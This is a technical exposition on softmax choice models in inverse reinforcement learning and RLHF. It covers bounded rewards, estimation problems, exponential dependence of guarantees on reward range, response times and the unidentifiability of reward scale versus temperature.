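Control as inference requires rewards of zero or less, but this doesn't limit how strongly an agent can prefer one option to another, since rewards of 0 and −100 both qualify. Choice probabilities have limits tighter than 0 and 1 only when reward has both an upper and a lower bound. Those limits depend on the reward range R, the largest reward the model allows minus the smallest.

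### Ceilings and floors

The rewards of two options differ by at most R, so their log-odds are at most βR and their odds at most exp(βR). With n options, the best one has its highest probability when it has the largest allowed reward and all the others have the smallest:

P(best) ≤ exp(βR) / (exp(βR) + n − 1) = 1 / (1 + (n−1) exp(−βR)).

An option has its lowest probability in the opposite case, when it has the smallest allowed reward and all the others have the largest:

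P(i) ≥ 1 / (1 + (n−1) exp(βR)).

In the opening example, R is 2 and the ceiling is 0.787. The agent chooses the best option with probability 0.665, which is below the ceiling because the middle option is worth more than the minimum.

| Options | Ceiling at βR = 1 | Floor at βR = 1 | βR needed for a ceiling of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 0.232 | 0.039 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.004 | 9.2 |
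| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.0004 | 11.5 |

The last column comes from solving the ceiling formula for βR, which gives ln(p/(1−p)) + ln(n−1) for a ceiling of p. With R = 1 and ten options, β must be at least 6.8 before the agent can choose the best option 99% of the time.

Such a ceiling is easy to introduce by accident. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) defines a reward between 0 and 1 for each response of a language model, and puts the difference between two rewards into the logistic function with no multiplier. Taken literally, this means people never prefer one response to another more than 73% of the time, even if one is correct and the other is gibberish.

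### From a bound per step to a bound on Q-values

In a sequence of decisions, Q-values can vary widely even when the reward for each step is narrowly bounded. If each step's reward lies between 0 and R, the optimal Q-values of two actions can differ by as much as R/(1−γ), the discounted total of earning R at every step. The table below shows the effect for two actions with R = 1 and β = 1.

| γ | Largest possible gap in Q-values | Ceiling on the better action |
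|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.881 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

Soft Q-values can differ by even more, because a choice among n equal actions adds τ ln n to a state's value. If some states offer one action and others offer n, the largest gap is (R + γτ ln n)/(1−γ). With R = 1, τ = 1, γ = 0.9 and up to ten actions, the largest gap is 30.7 instead of R/(1−γ) = 10.

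An agent reaches these limits only if one action leads to the best reward forever and another to the worst. In the earlier two-room example, γ was 0.9 and the reward for liking room A ranged from 0 to 1, so the limit was 10. The gap was only 0.9 because the agent could change rooms at the next step. More generally, suppose the environment is deterministic and, within k steps of taking the worse action, the agent can reach the state it would have been in had it taken the better one. The gap in optimal Q-values is then at most R(1−γ^k)/(1−γ). For R = 1, k = 2 and γ = 0.99, this is 1.99 instead of 100. A modeller therefore needs to know how long an action's effects last to infer much about choice probabilities from a per-step bound.

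### Fitting a reward with too narrow a range

Suppose a shop offers each of three products alongside the same alternative, and customers choose the products 80%, 95% and 99% of the time. With β = 1 and no bound on rewards, the products' rewards exceed the alternative's by the log-odds of these choices, which are 1.39, 2.94 and 4.60. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the estimated difference is 1 for all three products, and the fitted model predicts that customers choose each of them 73% of the time.

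A bound can also change the relative sizes of the gaps. Fitting rewards with a range of 1 to unlimited data from the agent in the opening example gives 0, 0.186 and 1, with predicted probabilities of 0.203, 0.245 and 0.552. The agent's two reward gaps are equal, but the second fitted gap is more than four times the first because the worst and best options are at the bounds, while the middle option's reward can adjust until the model matches that option's observed frequency exactly.

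An analyst can detect a reward range that is too narrow by looking for estimates exactly at a bound and predictions more even than the data. The usual standard errors are also wrong for estimates at a bound, since they are valid only if the estimate could have moved in either direction. Widening the range or raising β fixes the problem. If the analyst estimates β along with the rewards, β can grow to make up for the narrow range, so the bound only sets the scale.

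### When one option always wins

Without a bound, the estimate can be infinite. Suppose an agent picks A over B in all 20 of 20 choices, and let d be the log-odds of picking A. The likelihood of the data is

[1 / (1 + exp(−d))]²⁰,

which is 0.002 at d = 1, 0.874 at d = 5 and 0.999 at d = 10. It keeps rising and never reaches a maximum. A fitting program stops when the improvement becomes too small to notice, so the number it reports depends on its stopping rule.

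The likelihood can also lack a maximum when choices are not perfectly consistent. If every item in one group beats every item in another whenever the two meet, raising all the winning group's rewards by the same amount always improves the fit between groups and leaves probabilities within each group unchanged. The same problem arises when rewards depend on features. If a commuter sometimes takes the bus and sometimes the train, but always takes the cheaper one, the estimated coefficient on price is infinite.

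An infinite estimate of the log-odds doesn't show that the agent never errs. An agent with true log-odds of 5 picks the better option 99.3% of the time and makes 100 choices without an error about half the time. Twenty consistent choices set only a lower limit on the log-odds. If the log-odds were below 1.8, the chance of 20 out of 20 would be less than 5%.

### Priors, penalties, hard bounds and lapses

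The table compares common responses to this problem. It gives the estimated log-odds of picking A after an agent has picked it every time.

| Method | After 20 choices | After 2,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | infinite | infinite |
| Normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 | 3.83 | 7.75 |
| Half a choice added to each option's count | 3.71 | 8.29 |
| Hard bound of 5 | 5 | 5 |
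| Lapse probability of 2% | infinite | infinite |

The estimates under the normal prior are the most probable values of d given the data. Maximizing the log-likelihood minus a penalty of d²/18 gives the same estimates, so a penalty and a prior differ only in how the analyst justifies them. The estimate depends heavily on the prior's standard deviation, or equivalently the strength of the penalty, which the analyst sets before seeing the data. After 20 choices, the estimate is 2.1 with a standard deviation of 1 and 5.8 with a standard deviation of 10.

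A prior is more useful if the analyst keeps the whole range of plausible rewards instead of a single estimate. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) does this for an agent that applies softmax to its optimal Q-values. The method fits an approximate normal distribution over Q-values, balancing the likelihood of the observed actions against how close the implied reward distribution stays to the prior. Uncertainty makes the predictions less extreme. In this approximation, a Q-value gap with a mean of 5 gives a choice probability of 0.993 at β = 1 if the gap is certain, but 0.85 if it has a standard deviation of 5.

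A hard bound is a good choice when the analyst knows a real limit on reward. Otherwise, the estimate in a case like this one is the bound, and more data will not change it.

A lapse probability addresses a different problem. The agent ignores the rewards with probability λ and picks at random, so that

P(i) = (1 − λ) × [softmax probability of i] + λ/n.

Every option now has a probability of at least λ/n and at most 1 − λ(n−1)/n. With two options and λ = 0.02, those limits are 0.01 and 0.99. The likelihood of 20 choices of A out of 20 still rises with d, so the estimate of d remains infinite. A fixed lapse probability can even make a finite estimate infinite. If the agent picks A in 199 of 200 choices, plain softmax gives log-odds of 5.3, but a model with λ = 0.02 can't reach 99.5% at any d, so the likelihood keeps rising with d and the estimate is infinite.

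Including lapses in the model keeps a few careless errors from distorting the rest of the fit. Suppose reward is in dollars, β is 1 per dollar, and an agent with a 2% lapse probability faces equal numbers of choices with gaps of $1 and $10. The agent takes the worse option in 1% of the $10 choices, while plain softmax at β = 1 would predict about 1 in 22,000. An analyst who leaves out lapses has to lower β to 0.61 to account for these errors. The fitted model then predicts that the agent takes the better option in 65% of the $1 choices, when the true figure is 73%.

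Estimating the lapse rate λ requires choices with large gaps between the options. If an agent takes the better of two options 90% of the time in a single repeated choice, a model with no lapses and log-odds of 2.2 fits as well as one with λ = 0.2 and a very large gap.

In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) infer payoffs from two players who each respond to the other by softmax. Their method uses the logarithms of observed action frequencies, which change sharply when a frequency is near zero, so they assume that every action has a probability of at least some positive number ξ. Bounded payoffs guarantee such a ξ through the floor formula above, but its value shrinks exponentially as the payoff range grows, and the constants in their error bounds depend on it.

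### How much one choice reveals

The closer a choice is to certain, the less it reveals about the size of the reward difference. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 changes the probability of taking the better option from 0.5 to 0.731, which an observer will soon notice, but raising them from 5 to 6 changes it only from 0.993 to 0.998.

The Fisher information about the log-odds of a choice between two options is p(1−p) per choice, where p is the probability of choosing one of them. This is also the slope of the logistic curve. After N choices, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 1/√(N p(1−p)).

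| Log-odds | p | p(1−p) | Choices needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 400 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 950 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 2.2 million |

A choice at log-odds of 5 provides about 1/38 as much information as one at 0. When the log-odds d is large, p(1−p) is close to exp(−d), so each extra unit of log-odds multiplies the number of choices needed for the same precision by about 2.7.

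An experimenter can measure a large gap with far fewer choices by using intermediate options. To measure a gap of 10, she can find four options that divide it into five gaps of 2, then add up the estimates. She then needs about 24,000 choices, instead of 2.2 million, for a standard error of 0.1 on the total. With steps of fixed size, the number of choices needed grows with the square of the gap rather than exponentially. This works only if intermediate options exist and the same softmax rule holds for all of them.

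### Guarantees that grow exponentially with the reward range

The same slope appears in the theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of a program's outputs and the program learns to produce outputs they prefer. Researchers usually assume that people choose between the two outputs by softmax with β = 1, which they call the Bradley–Terry model.

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. They limit the length of the weight vector to B and the length of each feature vector to L, so two rewards differ by at most 2LB. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum likelihood estimate from N comparisons has an error of at most C√((d + ln(1/δ))/N), measured along the feature differences in the data. C depends on the reward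 range because the information in a comparison can be as low as 1/(2 + exp(2LB) + exp(−2LB)). This is the value of p(1−p) when the choice probability p has log-odds of 2LB.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove a bound for a program that collects comparisons as it trains. In each of T rounds, their algorithm, XPO, takes a random prompt and draws one response from the current policy and one from a fixed reference policy. A person or another model picks the better response, and XPO updates the policy, with a bonus for moving probability away from the reference policy's responses. A policy's score J is its expected reward minus w times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy. The theorem assumes that:

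- comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the total reward of every response lies between 0 and R_max;
- the set Π of candidate policies is finite and contains the policy π* with the highest score;
- for every candidate policy and every response, the logarithm of the ratio between the candidate's probability and the reference policy's lies between −V_max/w and V_max/w;
- each action has a certain result, as when a language model adds a word to a text.

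The bound also uses a number C_cov, which is small if a single distribution over responses can cover everything the candidate policies are likely to produce. With a suitable weight on the bonus and probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy π̂ from the T rounds satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ c (V_max + R_max) exp(2R_max) √[C_cov ln(|Π|T/δ) ln²(T) / T],

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. Because the error falls with the square root of T, the factor exp(2R_max) in the error becomes exp(4R_max) in the number of rounds. Adding 1 to the reward range multiplies the rounds that the theorem requires by at least 55. Xie and colleagues leave this factor out of their short formula for the number of rounds, so a reader who looks only there will miss it.

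The theorem gives a sufficient number of rounds, but fewer might be enough. In a footnote, Xie and colleagues call the exponential dependence "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model" and note that all earlier guarantees for the model have it too.

Long tasks make the problem worse. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that when people compare whole sequences and every step can earn reward, the range of total reward grows in proportion to the number of steps. It proposes asking people to compare two actions in the same state by their optimal Q-values instead. This helps when the agent can soon recover from a bad action, because the two Q-values are then close. However, people must judge how well each action would turn out if the agent acted optimally afterward, and the method assumes that each action's advantage is linear in known features.

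### Removing the exponential

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed that the dependence is avoidable. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* traces it to the choice of comparison response. Suppose the reference policy's response has a reward of 0, the current policy's has 9 and a better one has 10. The current and better responses beat the reference response 99.988% and 99.995% of the time, so these comparisons barely distinguish them. The better response beats the current one 73% of the time when the two are compared directly.

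Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore runs in about R_max stages and uses the policy from each stage as the comparison policy for the next. Each stage produces a policy whose reward exceeds the comparison policy's by at least a constant amount, until the gap is small enough for preferences to reveal differences in reward. This resembles measuring a large gap through intermediate options, except that the algorithm has to find those options during training.

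To come within ε of the best expected reward, SE-POPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to

d R_max⁷ ln(|𝓡|/δ) / ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors, where |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions. Doubling the reward range from 5 to 10 multiplies this by 128, while the factor exp(4R_max) in the XPO guarantee grows by about 485 million.

The guarantee still assumes the Bradley–Terry model and a known reward range. The true reward must be among the candidates, and the best policy must not be too far from the reference policy. The main theorem also assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another is a linear function of d known features. If the reward is linear in some features, this probability is not linear in the same features, because the logistic function is nonlinear, so d may have to be much larger. Chen and colleagues say that they can extend their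 results beyond linear preferences by using a more general measure of complexity.

Their experiments give only weak support to the theory. They trained a language model with eight billion parameters for three rounds, using a reward model in place of human judges. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO's win rate was 73.3%, against 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for a method without an exploration bonus. These gaps are small, and they didn't vary the reward range in this comparison. In a separate test that bears more directly on the explanation, the distribution of rewards hardly changed between the second and third rounds when one response in each pair always came from the initial model. It improved more when both responses came from the latest policy.

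*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) states all its guarantees in terms of comparison probabilities rather than rewards. This avoids dividing by the slope of the logistic curve, but a policy can then do well by this measure while losing a lot of reward. If the comparison response has reward 0, a policy with reward 5 is preferred to it only 0.7 percentage points less often than a policy with reward 10.

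Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also measure success by preference probabilities, but they need estimates of reward gaps to decide what to explore. If gaps can be as large as S, the slope of the curve can be as low as about exp(−S). The theoretical width of their confidence intervals grows as the inverse of that slope, so the exploration bonus again grows exponentially with S. In practice, they replace the theoretical width with one set from past comparisons, which avoids this exponential growth, but the bonus no longer has the proven width.

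Even when regret grows slowly with the number of rounds, its bound can depend exponentially on other quantities. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proves regret that grows only polylogarithmically with the number of rounds, even when preferences are cyclic and no single reward can explain them. The proof assumes that the data cover all the features and that the slope of the choice curve never falls below a positive number κ. With a logistic curve, κ shrinks exponentially as the allowed strength of preference grows, and the headline rates omit it. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) has a Bradley–Terry bound with a factor of exp(2η), where η is the inverse of the weight on the penalty for diverging from the reference policy, so the factor grows exponentially as that weight's inverse increases.

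### Using the time a choice takes

People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, so response times can reveal the size of a reward difference when the choices are nearly certain. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up at an average rate equal to the reward difference x until it reaches +1 or −1, and the person picks the corresponding option. The log-odds are 2x, as in a softmax rule with β = 2, and the average response time is tanh(x)/x.

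Doubling x from 2.5 to 5 raises the probability of taking the better option only from 0.993 to 0.99995, but halves the average response time, from 0.39 to 0.20. If the choice is coded as +1 or −1, its average divided by the average response time is exactly x. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio to help a model adapt to people whose preferences it hasn't seen.

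For a single repeated choice with a known average response time, the formulas of Sawarni and colleagues give the following values for the number of choices times the variance of the estimate of x.

| Reward difference x | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 38 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5,500 | 5 |

The variance grows exponentially with x when the analyst uses only choices, and roughly in proportion to x when she also uses response times. Sawarni and colleagues prove that estimating the average response times from data does not reduce their estimator's precision in large samples, provided that those estimates converge fast enough.

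The earlier study *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also found, in simulations based on three real datasets, that its algorithm made fewer errors in identifying the best option when it used response times. That algorithm chose which questions to ask, whereas Sawarni and colleagues' method uses comparisons already collected.

The improvement depends on the drift-diffusion model being right. The analyst must also separate time spent deciding from time spent reading, which is harder for long texts than for pictures. Sawarni and colleagues treat the reading time and the decision threshold as known in their main analysis, and design their method so that small errors in the reading time have little effect. They also assume that one reward function describes everyone once the features account for differences between people. If some people generally answer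 faster than others, an analyst who ignores this could mistake their speed for strong preferences.

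## Fixing or estimating the scale of the reward

A softmax agent with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and a temperature of 1 takes the best option 66.5% of the time, and so does one with rewards of 0, 10 and 20 and a temperature of 10. Softmax divides each reward by the temperature, so multiplying the rewards and the temperature by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged.

Response times don't fix the scale of the reward. In the drift-diffusion model, multiplying the reward difference, the decision threshold and the standard deviation of the noise by the same positive constant leaves the predicted choices and response times unchanged. Response times help an analyst measure the reward difference relative to the noise, but the size of the noise remains unknown.

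### Scaling reward and temperature together

The same result holds for sequences of decisions. Let Q be the soft Q-value for the reward r at temperature τ. Multiply r and τ by k, and try kQ as the solution of the new soft Bellman equation. The right-hand side becomes

k r(s, a) + γ E[kτ ln Σ_b exp(kQ(s′, b)/(kτ))] = k {r(s, a) + γ E[τ ln Σ_b exp(Q(s′, b)/τ)]} = kQ(s, a).

So kQ solves the new equation, and it is the only bounded solution if the reward is bounded and γ is below 1. The agent takes action a with probability proportional to exp(kQ(s, a)/(kτ)), which equals exp(Q(s, a)/τ), so its policy is unchanged. In a problem with a last step, the same result follows by working backward from that step, with or without discounting.

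The other two softmax rules give the same result. Under Boltzmann rationality, multiplying the rewards by k also multiplies the optimal Q-values by k, because taking a maximum preserves the scaling. Under the trajectory rule, every return is multiplied by k while β is divided by k.

The proof holds for any transition probabilities and any discount factor. The scale is therefore harder to recover than a potential, which an observer can often determine by watching the agent in a second environment. In the earlier two-room example, one agent earned 1 for each step begun in room A and had a temperature of 1. An agent that earns 5 for each such step and has a temperature of 5 presses each button as often as the first agent at any discount factor, and the two still behave identically if the buttons swap rooms. Cao and colleagues' method for recovering a reward from two agents therefore has to assume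 a known temperature. If the agents share an unknown temperature, the method recovers the reward only up to a multiplier and an added constant.

Virk and colleagues describe the problem as confusing a highly rational agent with low stakes with a highly irrational one facing high stakes. More choices give a better estimate of the product βr, but no number of choices can separate β from r. To separate them, the analyst needs either information from outside the choices or a convention.

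### Uses that depend on the scale

An analyst who only wants the best policy can ignore the scale. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant k multiplies the expected return of every policy by k, so the policies keep their order. Ratios of reward differences don't depend on the scale either. For example, the analyst doesn't need to know β to work out how many minutes of travel a commuter would accept to save a dollar, because β multiplies the value of both time and money and cancels in the ratio.

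The scale matters when the analyst combines the reward with something measured separately. Suppose an engineer learns a delivery robot's reward from human drivers, using the convention β = 1, and finds that a fast route is worth 3 more than a slow one. The engineer then subtracts 10 for every vase the robot breaks. If the fast route breaks a vase on one trip in five, the expected penalty is 2, so the robot still takes the fast route. But if the drivers' temperature was 0.5 in the units of the penalty, the fast route is worth only 1.5 more, and the robot should take the slow one.

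Comparing rewards between people also requires knowing the scale. Suppose a host has to pick one restaurant for two guests. Ann chooses Thai food over Italian 95% of the time, and Ben chooses Italian over Thai 73% of the time, so their log-odds are 2.9 and 1. If both have the same temperature, the Thai restaurant gives the larger total reward. If Ben's temperature is more than 2.9 times Ann's, the Italian restaurant does. Ben's choices alone can't settle which it is, because he could choose Italian 73% of the time with either a weak preference or a strong preference and careless choices.

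The same problem comes up when an engineer adds rewards learned from two sources. Setting β = 1 for both gives more weight to the less noisy source, whether or not its reward matters more.

### Conventions for the unit

The table applies five conventions to the opening example. Each row gives the choice probabilities 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665.

| Convention | Rewards | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 |
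| Shocks with a variance of 1 | 0, 0.78, 1.56 | 0.78 |
| Worst option 0, best option 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean of 0, length of 1 | −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Dollars, if the best option is worth $10 more than the worst | 0, 5, 10 | 5 |

Most software for logit models sets the temperature to 1, which gives the Gumbel shocks a variance of 1.64. Models with normal shocks often use a variance of 1, so the coefficients from the two models differ even when they fit equally well. For example, if an agent takes the better of two options 88.1% of the time, the reward difference is 2 in a logit model with a temperature of 1. It is 1.67 if each option has a normal shock with a variance of 1, and 1.18 if the difference between the two shocks has a variance of 1.

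A convention may also be implicit. Rawat and Rust write the temperature explicitly in their Bellman equations, but when they discuss identification they equate log-odds with differences in Q-values, which is correct only at a temperature of 1.

Fixing the scale of the noise makes it hard to compare coefficients across groups. Suppose the same model is fitted to commuters in two cities, and the coefficient on travel time is −0.2 in the first and −0.1 in the second. Commuters in the second city may mind travel half as much, or their choices may be twice as noisy. If the coefficients on price, comfort and walking distance are also half as large there, extra noise is the simpler explanation. Comparing two models of one city can mislead in the same way. Adding a relevant attribute usually makes all the other coefficients larger in magnitude, because the noise no longer includes that attribute's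 effect.

### Fixing the size of the whole reward

When reward is a weighted sum of features, the analyst can fix the length of the weight vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Weights of 3 per kilometre and 4 per hour have a length of 5. Dividing by 5 gives weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and changes a temperature of 1 to 0.2. If the analyst measures distance in metres instead, the first weight is 0.003, the length is almost exactly 4, and the normalised temperature is 0.25. A temperature reported under this convention therefore depends on the units of the features.

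Another convention, used in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), requires every reward to be nonnegative and the rewards for all state-action pairs to sum to one. The scale then depends on the zero point. Rewards of 0 and 1 already sum to one, but adding 1 to each gives 1 and 2, which become 1/3 and 2/3 after division by their sum. The gap shrinks from 1 to 1/3, even though adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probabilities in a single choice.

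The remedy is to remove the additive freedom before dividing. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this to measure how different two rewards are. For each reward, they consider every version that differs only by potential shaping or by shifting reward between an action's outcomes without changing its expected value, and choose the one with the smallest length. They then divide each chosen version by its length and take half the distance between the two results. For a repeated choice in one state, removing the additive freedom means subtracting the mean. Rewards of (0, 1, 2) and (10, 12, 14) are then at distance 0, while (0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0) are at distance 1, the maximum.

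### Anchoring two rewards

An analyst can assign 0 to one option and 1 to another, just as the Celsius scale assigns 0 to the freezing point of water and 100 to its boiling point. This removes the free constant and the free multiplier. The temperature then follows from choices between the two options. If the agent chooses the better one 95% of the time, β is 2.9.

The anchors should be far enough apart for the analyst to measure the gap well. If the agent chooses one anchor over the other in 55 of 100 choices, the log-odds are 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20, so the analyst would have to divide every other reward difference by a number that may well be zero. If the agent chooses the better anchor in 88 of 100 choices, the standard error is only about 15% of the log-odds. Using the same anchors for several people assumes that the gap between the anchors matters equally to everyone.

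In a sequential problem with an unknown temperature, knowing the reward of one anchor action in every state isn't enough to determine the other rewards. In the earlier case of 10 states and 4 actions, the anchors leave 30 unknown rewards. As Rawat and Rust explain, the policy provides just enough numbers to solve for them if the temperature is given. If it isn't, there are 31 unknowns, and the analyst needs one more known reward. For example, if the anchor action earns zero in every state, one known nonzero reward for another action sets the scale of the rest.

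### Calibrating with money

Money provides a unit that has meaning outside the model. Suppose two offers are alike on average except that one pays $2 more, and an agent takes the higher-paying offer 88% of the time. The log-odds are ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2.0. If each extra dollar adds 1 to the reward, β is 2.0/2, or 1 per dollar.

The same agent chooses a good over nothing 95.3% of the time, which gives log-odds of 3.0. Dividing by β, which is 1 per dollar, makes the good worth $3, provided that β is the same in both tasks. If β were 0.5 per dollar when the agent chose the good, the good would be worth $6.

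Errors in both measurements affect the estimated value of the good. With 200 choices in each task, β and the log-odds for the good each have a standard error of about 11%, so the estimated value has a standard error of about 16%, or 50 cents.

An experimenter who varies the price of the good doesn't need to use a β from another task. At a price of p dollars, the log-odds that the agent buys are β(v − p), where v is the value of the good in dollars. The table shows how often the agent would buy.

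| Price | Log-odds of buying | Probability of buying |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 3 | 0.953 |
| $2 | 1 | 0.731 |
| $3 | 0 | 0.500 |
| $5 | −2 | 0.119 |

Any two rows are enough to find β and v. Raising the price from zero to $2 lowers the log-odds by 2, so β is 1 per dollar. Dividing the log-odds at a price of zero by β gives v = $3. The value is also the price at which the agent buys half the time, so the experimenter can find it without calculating β.

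This method assumes that every dollar matters equally to the buyer, which is more plausible for small sums than for large ones. It also doesn't fully solve the problem of comparing people. If a poor buyer and a rich buyer would each pay $3 for the good, they value it equally in dollars, but giving up $3 may be a greater loss to the poor buyer.

### Estimating the temperature in a game

Virk and colleagues estimate reward and temperature from the behaviour of two players in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, with an unknown weight vector θ whose length is fixed to make the estimation possible. Each player chooses actions by softmax on their expected payoffs, given how often the opponent takes each action, and both players have the same temperature.

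Under softmax, the difference in expected payoff between two actions equals the temperature times their log-odds. If μ(a) is the probability that the first player takes action a, then for every action other than action 1,

(expected payoff of a) − (expected payoff of 1) = τ ln[μ(a)/μ(1)].

The second player's actions give similar equations with the signs reversed. A game with m actions for one player and n for the other provides m + n − 2 equations. The expected payoff differences are linear in θ, so the analyst can stack the equations as

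Xθ = τy,

where y contains the log-odds and X contains the expected differences in the features. The estimator, which belongs to a framework called Blind-IGT, takes four steps:

1. Count how often each player takes each action.
2. Use these frequencies to calculate X and y.
3. Regress y on X by least squares. The coefficients estimate θ/τ.
4. Divide the assumed length of θ by the length of those coefficients to estimate τ, then multiply the coefficients by τ to estimate θ.

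Suppose the true weights are 3 and 4 and the temperature is 2. With unlimited data, the regression gives 1.5 and 2, a vector of length 2.5. An analyst who knows that θ has length 5 calculates a temperature of 5/2.5 = 2 and recovers the weights. An analyst who assumes a length of 1 gets a temperature of 1/2.5 = 0.4 and weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The ratio of the weights is right, but the temperature and both weights are one fifth of their true values.

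The theorem requires two conditions for a unique answer. X must have full column rank, which means that any change in the weights changes at least one expected payoff difference. At least one player must also take some actions more often than others. The second condition follows from the first whenever the weights are not all zero, because a full-rank X and a nonzero θ make at least one of the log-odds nonzero.

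Matching pennies is a simple game in which both conditions fail. Each player chooses heads or tails, and the first player wins a fixed amount if the choices match and loses it otherwise. Both players choose heads half the time whatever the stakes and the temperature, so their choices contain no information about either.

When X does not have full rank, the analyst can still report the set of weights and temperatures that come close to satisfying the equations. For this set to contain all the right answers with high probability, the analyst must supply an upper limit on the temperature as well as the length of θ.

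Virk and colleagues tested the estimator on 50 random games with ten actions per player and five features. The weights had length 1 and the temperature was 2. Each analysis used 10,000 samples.

| Temperature used by the analyst | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Estimated from the known length | 0.124 |
| 2, the true value | 0.140 |
| 1 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 1.045 |

Assuming a temperature of 1 halves the estimated weights, which by itself produces an error of 0.5. Assuming a temperature of 4 doubles them, which produces an error of 1. Almost all the extra error in the last two rows therefore comes from getting the scale of the weights wrong, not their direction.

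Virk and colleagues gave their estimator the true length of θ, which makes the comparison with the true temperature less impressive than it looks. They present the result as accurate recovery without prior knowledge of the temperature, but either number can be calculated from the other using the same regression. In a separate test, with 20 actions per player and a true length of 5, they varied the assumed length from a tenth to ten times the true one. The estimated temperature changed in proportion, while the error in the direction of the weights stayed low.

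They also extend the method to games with many states, where players respond to Q-values. They fix the length of the weights that describe the Q-values, then use the soft Bellman equation to recover the rewards. An analyst is less likely to know this length in advance, since Q-values depend on the discount factor and on everything that happens later.

### Several sources with the same reward

When two people share a reward function, their choices show how noisy one is relative to the other. Suppose an expert takes the better of two options 95.3% of the time and a novice 73.1% of the time. Their log-odds are 3 and 1, so the expert's β is three times the novice's. The reward difference could be 1, with β values of 3 and 1, or 2, with β values of 1.5 and 0.5. Adding a third person gives another ratio but still doesn't determine the overall scale of the β values.

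With 200 choices from each person, the estimated ratio of 3 has a standard error of about 0.6. More pairs of options would improve the estimate and would also test the assumption of a shared reward. If the expert chooses the better option of a second pair 81.8% of the time, the novice should choose it 62.2% of the time. If the novice also chooses it 81.8% of the time, the ratio is 3 for the first pair and 1 for the second, and no single β per person fits both pairs with a shared reward.

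The same reasoning applies to different types of feedback from one person. Someone may show a robot how to do a task and also compare recordings of the robot's attempts, making more errors in one than in the other. The engineer can estimate the ratio of the two β values only if both types of feedback depend on some of the same reward differences.

Without that overlap, assuming equal β values can distort the estimated reward. Suppose saving a minute and giving a smooth ride are each worth 1. The demonstrations vary only in speed and have a β of 3, while the comparisons vary only in comfort and have a β of 1. An engineer who assumes β = 1 for both concludes that a minute is worth three smooth rides. The model fits both datasets perfectly, so more data of the same kind will not reveal the error.

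If each feature had its own β, choices would no longer identify even the ratios between the feature weights. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses such a model, in which each feature's β multiplies its weight in the exponent. In its example, a person demonstrates how to carry a cup of coffee across a table and pays close attention to some features of the task but not to others. If the cup passes a laptop at varying distances, the person may not care about the laptop or may not have been paying attention to it. Either would make the product of β and the weight close to zero for that feature, so the demonstrations can't distinguish between them.

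Merker and colleagues get the missing information by asking the person for new demonstrations. Their program looks for features that vary more across the original demonstrations than they would if the person had attended to them. It lists the uncertain features for the person and requests demonstrations that take them into account. When it fits the weights, the program uses a higher β for the new demonstrations than for the old ones. The request to attend to those features justifies the higher β, which the original demonstrations alone could not do.

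### When a wrong β only changes the unit

An analyst who assumes an inverse temperature of b when the true value is β will infer rewards that are β/b times the true ones. With unlimited data, the model still predicts every choice probability correctly. Because the inferred reward is a positive multiple of the true one, it also ranks all policies correctly in any environment and at any discount factor.

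This assumes that the rest of the model is right and that the analyst could choose any reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that, for both Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, a wrong temperature is the only error in the model of behaviour that still leads to a reward that ranks all policies correctly. The true temperature may depend on the agent's reward, as long as the temperature is the same in every state.

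Fixing β at 1 can rank plans wrongly if the true β differs between choices. Suppose a driver passes two junctions, and her choice at the first doesn't affect what happens at the second. The better exit is worth 1 more than the other at the first junction and 2 more at the second. Her β is 3 at the first junction, where she is careful, and 1 at the second, where she is tired. An analyst who assumes β = 1 at both infers differences of 3 and 2, so he wrongly prefers a plan that takes the better exit only at the first junction to one that takes it only at the second.

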